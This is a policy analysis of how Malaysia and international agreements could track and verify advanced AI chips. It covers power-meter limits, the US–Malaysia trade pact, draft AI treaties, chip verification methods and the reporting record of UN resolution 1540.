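Malaysia's permit rule was already in force when the rack arrived. If the rack then left through a Malaysian port, either nobody declared it as a controlled server or no official acted on the declaration. The Rakyat Post writes that the government admits it has no specific law against re-exports, but quotes nobody saying so. Johari said, more tentatively, that the Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used.

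### The disclosure plan and the buyer list

On 12 November Johari announced that Malaysia would pass a law to fill the gap. Data centres would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import. The government also wanted to know who operated each site and where it was. It had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 had begun operating.

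On 24 November he narrowed the plan to GPUs under American export controls. He also said that the ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China, and that it had not officially notified operators of the American rule because it was still asking Washington to clarify it. The Digital Ministry expects to bring its data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The American rule's 90-day deadline falls in mid-February, so data centres with large Chinese customers will have to meet BIS's requirements before Malaysia has its own law.

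The narrower duty means less paperwork, but it makes the Malaysian count depend on American definitions. If BIS changed its threshold, the Malaysian total could rise or fall even if no chips entered or left the country. The count would presumably exclude chips made in China, such as Huawei's, so the government still could not report how much AI computing power the country has.

Operators also need one clear test for which chips count. By 30 November the government had told data centres using chips "of five nanometres and below" to follow the American rule, according to The Rakyat Post. That figure describes the manufacturing process, but the American rule and Malaysia's own directive are based on computing power. An operator who went by the manufacturing process would leave out Nvidia's older A100, a 7-nanometre chip, even though its TPP of 4,992 is above the directive's limit.

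Getting a buyer list from Washington would be quicker than passing a new law. Johari asked in Parliament how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules without knowing the importers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*. He had also urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. Nvidia may not have all the names, because it sells many chips to server makers. In the Shanghai case, the server maker Gigabyte traced the Malaysian customer. Neither company would have a record of resales that nobody reported.

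Even so, a list would give customs somewhere to start. An inspector who knew that a company had received 72 chips could go to its data centre and ask to see them. BIS will be collecting much of this information anyway, so the US government could probably help with little extra work.

### Why power use cannot reveal a chip count

Utility companies can meter a data centre's electricity use independently of what the data centre declares. Tom's Hardware, a technology website that The Vanguard USA cites, argues that electricity figures could expose discrepancies but that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone.

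Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts of capacity from a data-centre company called DayOne, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*. Suppose the meter at a site of that size shows an average draw of 18 megawatts. Then:

site power = number of chips × rated power per chip × utilisation × overhead

Utilisation here means a chip's average power draw as a share of its rated power. Overhead is a multiplier that accounts for the site's other power use, such as ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. We assume utilisation of 50 to 90 per cent and overhead of 1.5 to 2.2. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and the newer B200 at about 1,000 watts.

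| Chip rating | Chips if utilisation is 50% and overhead 1.5 | Chips if utilisation is 90% and overhead 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 watts | 34,286 (525 watts each) | 12,987 (1,386 watts each) |
| 1,000 watts | 24,000 (750 watts each) | 9,091 (1,980 watts each) |

The same meter reading could come from anywhere between about 9,100 and 34,300 chips. Knowing the chip model narrows the range, but even if every chip is an H100, the highest count is more than two and a half times the lowest.

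A dishonest operator could hide the diversion of many chips within that range. Suppose it declares 20,000 H100s at a site that draws 18 megawatts, or 900 watts per chip. If it secretly ships 5,000 of them to China and runs the rest harder, so that the site still draws 18 megawatts, the figure rises to 1,200 watts per chip. Both figures are plausible, so the meter readings would not reveal that a quarter of the chips were gone.

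Renting chips to Chinese customers is even harder to detect from a site's power use. The 758 H100s that would put a data centre over the American limit use between 0.4 and 1.05 megawatts on these assumptions, or 2 to 6 per cent of the site's total. If the operator moved them from a Malaysian customer to a Chinese one doing similar work, the power reading would not change.

Meters are better at detecting large false declarations. If an operator declared 20,000 H100s and its site drew only 2 megawatts, that would be 100 watts per chip. Most of the chips would have to be switched off, still in boxes or somewhere else, and an inspector should visit the site. To find out which, the inspector would need the serial numbers, which also connected the Shanghai rack to Malaysia. Tom's Hardware notes that Johari did not say whether operators would have to disclose models and serial numbers, or whether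 anyone would inspect the sites.

### What Malaysia promised the United States

Malaysia and the United States signed a trade agreement on 26 October 2025 that deals with export controls directly. Article 5.2 of The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says that Malaysia "shall":

- through its own regulatory process, "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", stop its companies from undermining them, and cooperate in controlling sensitive goods and technologies under the existing multilateral regimes
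- cooperate, within its own laws, with a view to restricting its nationals' dealings with people and companies on American blacklists
- explore setting up a system to review foreign investment for security risks

In return, if the United States decides that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may" take this into account when it applies its own export controls.

The promise to align is very broad. It covers rules that Washington makes alone, and "in force" could mean the controls of October 2025 or those at any later date. The second reading would include the November 2026 rule. Malaysia's government downplayed the promise. According to MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), the article "merely" says that the two countries will cooperate, subject to Malaysian law. The text does leave the lawmaking to Malaysia, but the ministry's answer omits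 the word "align".

Article 5.2 contains no reporting duty, so Malaysia need not tell the United States how many chips it has, which permits it has refused or whom it has prosecuted. The article also does not require the United States to give Malaysia data, training or money, so it does not entitle Johari to the buyer list.

Unlike the export control article, Article 6.2 requires Malaysia to provide information about its subsidies to manufacturers if the United States asks in writing. Copying that clause into the export control article would have given the United States totals but not necessarily importers' names, because the clause exempts company-specific information that Malaysian law protects.

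The most obvious way for Malaysia to collect its own data is to license imports, but another provision, Article 2.1, bars it from using import licences in a way that restricts American goods. A licence that officials issued automatically, just to record the buyer, would probably be allowed, but one they could refuse might not be. The article covers only goods that originate in the United States, so it is unclear how far it would protect Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

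None of this binds Malaysia yet, because the agreement is not in force. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the deal, and in March Johari called the agreement "null and void", according to Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026). The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) notes that the agreement's status then became less clear, because Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington. By July Johari was promising to consult members of parliament before a decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). An economist cited in VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap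 duties at 19%* said the agreement was still unratified in late November.

Both governments still use the agreement as a bargaining tool. Johari told Parliament on 1 December that American tariffs could reach 28 per cent and pointed to the agreement's promise of no more than 19, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* reports that American trade officials are considering a higher additional tariff, of up to 25 per cent, if they find Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. The tariffs formally concern excess factory capacity and forced labour, so it would be a guess to say that they will be used to punish weak chip controls. But Malaysia could still face higher tariffs for falling short of promises that are not yet legally binding.

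### Which gaps outside help could close

Missing data is the easiest problem for outsiders to solve, since Nvidia, the server makers and BIS already hold much of the data Malaysia wants. Foreign lawyers can help draft a bill to create the missing legal powers, as existing assistance programmes do for other export controls, but only Malaysia can pass it. MITI could clear up the mismatch between its directive and its press statement before any bill passes by adding the chips to its main list of controlled goods, which it said in July 2025 it was considering.

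Most data centre operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and no law had previously required them to disclose customer data, according to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted by The Jakarta Post. A new law could override those agreements, but it would help less with colocation, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling and the tenant brings its own chips. The landlord may not know who uses the chips, so the tenant would have to have a duty to disclose as well. Tan wants a secure reporting channel so that companies can tell the government about their customers without revealing them to competitors.

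Assistance would not remove Malaysia's commercial interest in data centres. MITI, which runs the permit office, describes itself as the "primary driver" in making Malaysia a preferred destination for investment. Mida, the agency that advised data centres to shut out the blacklisted companies, exists to attract investors. On 1 December Johari urged operators to go ahead with their projects, and the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told Parliament that he would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing and making chips in Malaysia. Officials therefore had reasons not to investigate smuggling very closely, though this does not prove that they ignored it.

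Commercial interest can also favour enforcement. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that banks had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres. DayOne told its lenders in late November that it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days. DayOne hopes to sell shares in the United States, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had to cut all links with Megaspeed to win back investors. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February, after the American investigation began. Both companies acted before Malaysia had a disclosure law. But an eviction doesn't show where the chips go next, and a tenant can move them to a landlord that makes fewer checks.

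### Singapore and Indonesia

Singapore has used fraud charges to prosecute without relying on export control law. In early 2025, it accused the three men in the Nvidia server case of misleading the server makers Dell and Super Micro about who would use the equipment, according to Gao and Hawkins. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, where the authorities said they had found no evidence of fraud. Malaysian prosecutors might be able to use the same approach if the customer that promised Gigabyte not to divert the Shanghai rack lied.

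Some of Indonesia's importers can be identified even though the country has no dedicated control system. Reuters reviewed shipping records from ImportGenius, a company that sells trade data, and found that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary had imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a unit of Gigabyte. An Indonesian official could have used the same records to start a list of importers.

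## Reporting duties in proposed and existing AI agreements

Malaysia has no right to the list of chip buyers that it requested from Washington. A treaty could create that right and require Malaysia to report its own chips in return. The most detailed draft so far is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American organisation wants to stop companies from building AI much smarter than humans because it thinks such AI could cause human extinction. The draft treaty would halt this work, possibly for decades. Governments that reject this aim could still use the draft's rules for counting chips.

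### The draft superintelligence agreement

Under the draft, states report to a Coalition Technical Body, which has divisions for tracking chips and checking how people use them. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, oversees this body, and either country can veto its decisions.

Article II makes a "covered chip cluster" reportable, defined as any set of chips in one place or network with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (253,440 TPP). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own a cluster, but many universities and small companies could. The American limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies is about 47 times as high.

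Article V gives each state 120 days to find every such cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. The state must update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before anyone moves AI chips, within the country or abroad. For a cross-border sale, the sending and receiving states coordinate the route and delivery with the Technical Body. Malaysia would therefore know about legal shipments before they arrived.

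The literal wording of the notice rule covers the sale of a single chip. But the commentary on the draft says it does not require registering every sale of loose chips, so negotiators would have to decide which reading they intend.

Under Article IV, states must report any training run above 10²² operations before it starts, with its code, its data and an estimate of its size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Runs above 10²⁴ operations are banned. The size of a reportable cluster follows from these limits:

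training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A small undeclared set of 16 running at half capacity could cross the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in 7.3 days, but would take two years to cross the ban threshold of 10²⁴.

Even a country with one university cluster of 40 H100s would have to keep a register and admit monitors. At half capacity, the cluster would pass 10²² operations in just under three days, so any longer training run would need approval from both sets of inspectors.

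The proposal's timetable suggests that many states would miss the 120-day deadline. Authorities would locate clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years to find the smallest. Owners should have declared their clusters by day 100, but unless they all did, the register would be incomplete at the deadline and a government could be in breach despite doing its best. A later deadline for small clusters would fix this, and most chips are in large facilities, but according to the proposal, staged deadlines give states more chances to hide chips.

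Under Article VI, exports of AI chips are presumed approved when sold to members and presumed denied when sold to non-members. Members can buy chipmaking equipment only if the Executive Council agrees, because a factory could keep making chips for years after its country left the treaty. The draft has no register of exported models. It lets people keep using existing AI models, since many have published weights that nobody can withdraw.

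Executive Council members pay the Technical Body's regular budget, so Malaysia or Indonesia would not have to contribute. But Articles II to XV do not require anyone to train local officials, draft laws or fund a national registry. The main benefit of joining is continued access to chips. Foreign inspectors would do some work that a weak ministry cannot, such as checking inventories and monitoring declared sites, so enforcement at known sites could improve even if the ministry stayed weak. Finding undeclared clusters would still depend largely on local police and customs.

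Under the draft agreement, a state that another member suspects of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. In November 2026 Malaysia could not have named its chip importers in that time. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include military strikes on data centres as a last resort. The draft has no separate procedure for a state that tried to comply and failed.

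### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) would leave most of the reporting to companies. He models his proposal on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that follow the safety rules of a new International AI Agency.

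Under Belfield's proposal, each chip would have a unique identifier. Makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a registry that tracks the chip from manufacture to destruction. Governments would separately collect and share limited, aggregate information about the data centres and large cloud computing jobs on their territory. Belfield does not specify a format or interval for this and suggests that technical working groups start on the details. In a later phase, the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip, and auditors would check the registry at random.

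Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would be quick to set up but would miss the part of the supply chain where chips tend to disappear. Gigabyte built the rack found in Shanghai but is not one of the six, so the six companies' reports would not have named Gigabyte's Malaysian customer.

A small ministry would find it much easier to report totals than to keep the register in the superintelligence draft. But Malaysia could not identify its importers from totals. It would benefit more if importing governments could search the company registry, and Belfield leaves open whether they could.

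The International AI Agency would also promote research, access to AI and the sharing of its benefits. But a state would need a working system of AI regulation before it could buy many chips, and the chip plan does not require anyone to help it build that system.

### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty with a general duty to report on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted it in May 2024. Article 24 requires each party to report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The report must explain what the party has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies, in a format the conference decides.

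The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania signed a month later, bringing the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). Signing does not make a state a party, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists Canada and Japan as having signed but not ratified. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so it does not count towards the three. It is unclear whether enough others had ratified by December 2026. If the EU was among the first five, no party has to report before September 2028.

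Even then, the reports need not mention chips, computing capacity or exports. The convention also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and national security is the main reason governments give for controlling chips. Parties also have some freedom in how they deal with private companies. Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" towards them instead of applying the convention's obligations to them directly, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

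Article 26 requires each party to give its own oversight bodies the powers, expertise and resources they need, which are largely what weak institutions lack. But the convention provides no money for this. Article 25 encourages but does not require parties to help non-members meet the convention's standards.

The table compares the three designs.

| | Draft superintelligence agreement | Secure Chips Agreement | Council of Europe convention |
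|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | States, partly from owners' declarations | Chip makers, sellers and resellers; states add totals | States |
| What | Clusters above 16 H100s, chip transfers, training above 10²² operations | Every chip transfer; aggregate data on data centres and large cloud jobs | Steps taken to apply the convention |
| How often | Register within 120 days, then at least every 90; notice before transfers and training | At each transfer; no interval for states | Within two years, then periodically |
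| To whom | Coalition Technical Body | A shared registry; other member governments | Conference of the Parties |
| Who checks | Technical Body, member states' inspectors and intelligence agencies | Random auditors, later the International AI Agency | The conference reviews reports; no inspections |
| Must anyone help? | No, though Executive Council members fund the Technical Body | No, though the agency would promote access to AI | No, only encouragement to help non-members |

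### Smaller steps towards disclosure

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found that international proposals for governing computing power were still conceptual or in early negotiations. No UN, G7 or US–China text from 2026 appears to call for governments to disclose how much computing power they have.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could begin by exchanging confidential annual reports on the purposes of their most consequential AI systems, the hardware that runs them, and the locations and sizes of their data centres. They would also give each other notice of large training runs. Other countries could then voluntarily report how many large data centres and models they have, using a standard form. A ministry with few staff could probably count the country's large data centres from planning and electricity records, even without knowing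 anything about the chips inside.

The superintelligence draft and Belfield's plan borrow mainly from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Neither is modeled on Security Council resolution 1540, which binds all UN members whether or not they sign anything.

### Checking a declaration

A false register may list chips that have left the country or omit chips that are still there. Inspectors can discover that listed chips are missing by looking for them, but they need other evidence to find unlisted chips.

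A registry is the easiest part to set up. Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that a central registry of chip owners and locations could be ready in under a year. Owners would register their chips and update the record after a sale. New chips are easier to include because they come from fewer than 20 factories, while millions of older chips are already in use without any central record.

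Governments can then compare their figures:

expected stock = previous stock + imports − re-exports − chips destroyed

Suppose a country starts the quarter with 40,000 chips. Exporting countries report shipping it 12,000 more, and it reports re-exporting 2,000 and destroying none. Its register should now show 50,000. If it shows 48,500, the missing 1,500 chips may be at sea, in a warehouse or with smugglers, and officials can use serial numbers to trace them.

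In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ten checks that they think the United States could introduce within about a year. The table gives their ratings for five of the checks, based on their own judgement rather than tests.

| Check | Who would do it | Already in use? | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Exporter, private auditor or BIS | Similar methods | Low |
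| Visiting the site | Private auditor or BIS | Yes | High |
| Inspecting by video | Private auditor or BIS | Similar methods | Medium |
| Recalling randomly chosen chips | Private auditor or BIS selects; owner sends them | No | High |
| Measuring signal delays | Chip makers build it; exporters or users run it | No | High |

Document checks are rated low because companies can forge papers and hide behind complicated ownership. Chips are also hard to track after a foreign company resells them unless governments cooperate, which a treaty could require.

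Checks based on signal delay work by sending a message to a chip from a server at a known place and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. The method is too imprecise to distinguish Singapore from neighbouring Johor, and it doesn't show who is renting the chip. It also works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot detect theft from a warehouse until the chip fails to appear online.

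Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They give no dollar figures for the other checks. Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Scher and Thiergart allowed two to four years for the same technology, but they wrote earlier and assumed that governments might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Such a government might extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use another machine to respond in its place. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that cheats could also take over the timing servers or use fast private lines to make a chip seem closer. Their "high" rating therefore seems generous if the suspect is a state.

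Recalling chips is cruder but harder to fake. An inspector picks serial numbers from the registry, and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. If the sample is small compared with the total, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of chips requested. If an operator has secretly shipped away a quarter of its chips, requesting ten gives a 94 per cent chance of catching it. If only 1 per cent are missing, ten requests give a less than 10 per cent chance, and it would take about 300 to reach 95 per cent. The same calculation applies to an inspector who checks random serial numbers on site. A weak ministry could use either method to catch large-scale diversion with little effort, provided it had a registry to draw from.

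Site visits can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, they showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check identities in advance and test that the machines work. Because BIS has too few resources to do this everywhere, the two also suggest using accredited private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

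None of these methods will find undeclared clusters. The IAEA's early inspections focused on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but may find it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100. They estimate that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The owners would have good reason not to declare them. Governments could offer to buy such chips or provide cheap electricity at a monitored site, though poorer states might struggle to pay for this.

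Checking what chips have been doing is harder still. Ansari notes that the EU's rules on large AI models and a since-revoked American order relied on companies' own figures for training. Chips with tamper-resistant counters could provide independent figures, but he cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that getting enough of them into use would take four more years. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating part of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust, which would require access to some of a country's most sensitive code. A treaty signed soon could therefore include checks on where chips are, but its members would have to take most reports about training largely on trust unless inspectors were on site.

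### Secrecy, sovereignty and absent states

Companies and governments may resist inspections because they fear losing trade or military secrets. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. He would limit visits to the largest clusters and have inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

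The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine training code and data on site but not remove storage devices, and would restrict physical access to sensitive facilities. But under Article X, the Technical Body "does not filter or withhold information" from the United States and China. Both would therefore receive a small state's complete register, including the location of any military clusters. The draft protects such a state better against leaks to its commercial rivals than against the two governments most able to exploit the information.

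Those two governments would also have more control over inspections. A challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at another state's request, needs the agreement of every Executive Council member. The United States and China could therefore each block a visit to their own sites, while Malaysia would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Malaysia could reject individual inspectors but could not refuse the inspection. The Council can also amend the treaty without a vote by the treaty's other members. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and lets the rules change quickly. Those reasons may explain why the United States and China would accept it, but they give smaller states little reason to trust it.

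Belfield expects critics to say that his plan divides the world unfairly into countries that may have advanced chips and countries that may not, as they say of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He replies that American export controls already restrict the whole market and that his agreement would offer excluded states a way to regain access. The American rule of November 2026 has strengthened this argument, because Belfield's agency would give Malaysia and Indonesia the written standard that the rule lacks.

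States that stay out are a problem for both plans. Belfield thinks his proposed agency would probably begin with American allies and leave out China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of spying. He expects the threat of losing access to chips to work because chips go out of date quickly, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile. The threat works less well on a country that makes its own chips, and China already produces some notable AI chips.

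Scher and colleagues would include China from the start. They think China and the United States could together persuade or pressure nearly all other states to join, but concede that in 2025 neither was worried enough about superintelligence to agree. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might have to take part without becoming a member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

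## Security Council resolution 1540 and export control assistance

The AI treaties proposed so far would bind only the states that joined them, but the UN Security Council can bind every UN member when it acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. On 28 April 2004 it used this power to adopt resolution 1540, which obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, smugglers and other private groups. The resolution also requires them to control exports of the materials and equipment needed to make such weapons. It is the closest legal precedent for a worldwide duty to control exports of AI chips.

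The Security Council adopted resolution 1540 two months after A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear physicist, confessed on television to running a network that sold nuclear technology. A factory near Kuala Lumpur had made parts for Libya's nuclear programme. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that the existing weapons treaties had different members and rules. Manufacturers, shippers and brokers were also increasingly selling weapons-related goods and knowledge.

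### What the resolution orders and what it requests

Paragraph 3 of UN *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) says that all states "shall" set up controls. States must police their borders, control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, check who the end users are, and punish violations. They must also control the financing and transport of exports that would contribute to proliferation. *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)*, from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), says that the resolution names no goods, so governments choose which to cover. The controls must be "appropriate" and "effective", and countries disagree about what those words mean.

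Paragraph 4 only "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months, and it sets no date for a second. Paragraph 7 "invites" but does not require states to offer help, if they can, when a state that lacks the laws, experience or money asks for it.

Resolution 1540 therefore shows what happens when every state must have controls and nobody must help. It is a weaker test of compulsory reporting.

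Some governments objected in 2004 that the Council's 15 members were making law for all other states. India asked who would monitor the monitors. The drafters responded by adding references to cooperation through regional and international organisations. The resolution includes no sanctions for states that do not comply, and the experts who assist its oversight committee have no agreed mandate to approach a government without being asked.

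### How reports become matrices

The Committee consists of all the members of the Security Council and can have up to nine experts. The experts enter the information about each country into a matrix, a standard table of the measures a state could take. The matrix covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons separately. For most measures, the experts record whether the state has a law and whether it has penalties or other means to enforce it.

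The matrix's part on borders and exports covers 16 subjects, including brokering, licensing, control lists, re-export and end-user controls. One is "intangible technology transfers", such as sending a design by email. If governments adapted the matrix for AI, transfers of model weights would fit under this subject.

According to the UN Security Council's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016), experts revised the Committee's matrices in 2014 and 2015, a working group of the Committee considered the drafts, and governments could comment before the Committee approved and published them. Each state's matrix then had 332 fields, 156 of them on borders and exports.

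National reports were once the main source for these tables, but the experts now rely more on laws and other official information that governments publish or give to other international bodies. A state can therefore improve its matrix without sending the Committee anything. This helps ministries with few staff, because outsiders do much of the compiling, but it also gives officials fewer occasions to review their own work.

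### Who has filed

Almost every state has now sent a first report, even though the resolution only requests one.

| Date | States that had never reported | Filing rate for first reports |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 25 | 87% |
| April 2016 | 17 | 91% |
| August 2025 | 8 | 96% |

Of the 17 states that had never filed a report by 2016, 13 were African. Nine states filed for the first time between the Committee's 2016 and 2022 reviews, six of them African, according to UNICRI's *Towards the Next Decade* (2024). That left eight, the same number given in the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, an account of the Committee's August 2025 briefing. The filing rate appears to have stopped rising at 185 of 193 states.

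Later reports are much rarer. Governments had sent the Committee 430 reports by April 2016, 331 of them between 2004 and 2008. More than a third of the reporting states had reported only once. A government that reported only in 2004 counts as having filed, just like one that sends updates. Malaysia filed its first report in 2004, six years before it had a comprehensive export control law.

In a survey cited by the Stimson Center, many of the responding national points of contact, the officials whom governments name to deal with the Committee, had trouble with reporting and did not clearly understand their own role. The survey reached 105 of the 123 states that had a point of contact in 2020 and received 34 replies. The officials who did not reply may well have had more trouble than those who did.

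Reporting can still be useful inside a government because it brings together officials from foreign affairs, trade, finance and other ministries who would otherwise deal with separate parts of the resolution. Stimson describes this coordination as an important side benefit but does not measure how much enforcement results.

### What the counts show

The average state had 93 measures in its matrix in 2008, 134 of a possible 330 in 2011, and 159 of a possible 332 in 2016. Between 2011 and 2016, the share rose by seven percentage points, from about 41 to 48 per cent, and the number of measures per state grew by nearly a fifth. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) incorrectly calls this a seven per cent increase in recorded measures.

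The gaps between regions are wide, and widest for border and export controls. The table gives the share of possible measures that the experts recorded in 2016.

| UN regional group | Bans on private groups obtaining weapons | Accounting for and securing materials | Border and export controls | All measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48% | 27% | 18% | 28% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 74% | 37% | 26% | 39% |
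| Asia-Pacific | 61% | 33% | 36% | 41% |
| Eastern Europe | 89% | 68% | 82% | 80% |
| Western Europe and others | 89% | 72% | 90% | 85% |
| World | 66% | 42% | 43% | 48% |

By the 2022 review, Africa's overall share was 38 per cent and Western Europe and others' was 86 per cent. UNICRI puts Africa's earlier figure at 30 per cent rather than 28, so the 2016 data may have been revised. Africa was catching up on either figure, but its share of border and export measures rose by only four percentage points between the two reviews, which would put it at about 22 per cent. Over the same years, six more African governments sent their first reports.

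African states had made most progress on criminal bans, with the share of them that had such bans rising by 19 percentage points between 2011 and 2016. A parliament can ban the private manufacture of nuclear weapons by adding a paragraph to the criminal code, but to license exports, a government needs a list of goods, an office with officials who understand them, and customs officers who can recognise them in a container. The number of states with each measure generally falls as the measures become more specialised. The figures are for nuclear items, except that the review gives a single figure for end-user and catch-all controls.

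| Measure | States in 2011 | States in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Border control law | 163 | 178 |
| Export control law | 116 | 137 |
| Licensing rules | 90 | 114 |
| Goods on a national control list | 79 | 94 |
| End-user controls | 71 | 77 |
| Technology on a national control list | 69 | 73 |
| Controls on brokers | 74 | 65 |
| Catch-all controls on unlisted goods | 59 | 60 |

Chayes and Chayes would expect this pattern, because the measures that demand the most administrative skill are the rarest. Downs and colleagues could also explain it, because a government gives up nothing by banning private nuclear weapons if nobody in the country is building one, whereas refusing export licences costs local firms money. The matrices cannot show which explanation is right, because the measures that need the most skill also tend to hurt trade.

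The low rows of the table matter most for AI chips. Officials would need end-user checks to learn who will use a server, broker controls to reach the traders who resell it, and technology controls to cover model weights. In 2016, 12 years after the duty became binding, well under half of the world's states had any of these for nuclear items.

More states also have laws than have measures to enforce them. In 2016, 146 states legally banned private groups from making nuclear weapons, and 117 had measures to enforce the ban. The gap was larger for keeping account of nuclear material in use, where 179 states had laws and 108 had enforcement measures. Only 65 states had specialised laws on brokers of nuclear items, but 60 had measures to enforce them.

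Even the enforcement column largely records whether penalties exist, not whether a state uses its laws, so both columns measure implementation. A state with a fine in its export law earns the mark even if no court has ever imposed it.

### Whether the resolution caused the improvement

Some of the progress probably had causes other than resolution 1540. The number of states with controls on financing illicit trade in nuclear items rose from 33 to 109 between 2011 and 2016, by far the largest rise among the export-related measures. According to the UN Security Council's 2016 review, these controls mostly come from laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, an area where a separate body, the Financial Action Task Force, was pressing governments to act. Similarly, most of the 179 states with legal rules on accounting for nuclear material had them because of agreements with the International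 Atomic Energy Agency. Bans on chemical weapons are more common than bans on nuclear or biological ones, and the Chemical Weapons Convention independently requires many of them.

The review notes that Africa's gains before 2016 coincided with closer contact between the Committee, African governments and the African Union. It also found that states with few measures in 2011 gained about 12 points on average, compared with about 4 for states that started with many. This is encouraging, but the second group had less room to improve, since a state that already had 90 per cent of the measures could not have gained 12 points.

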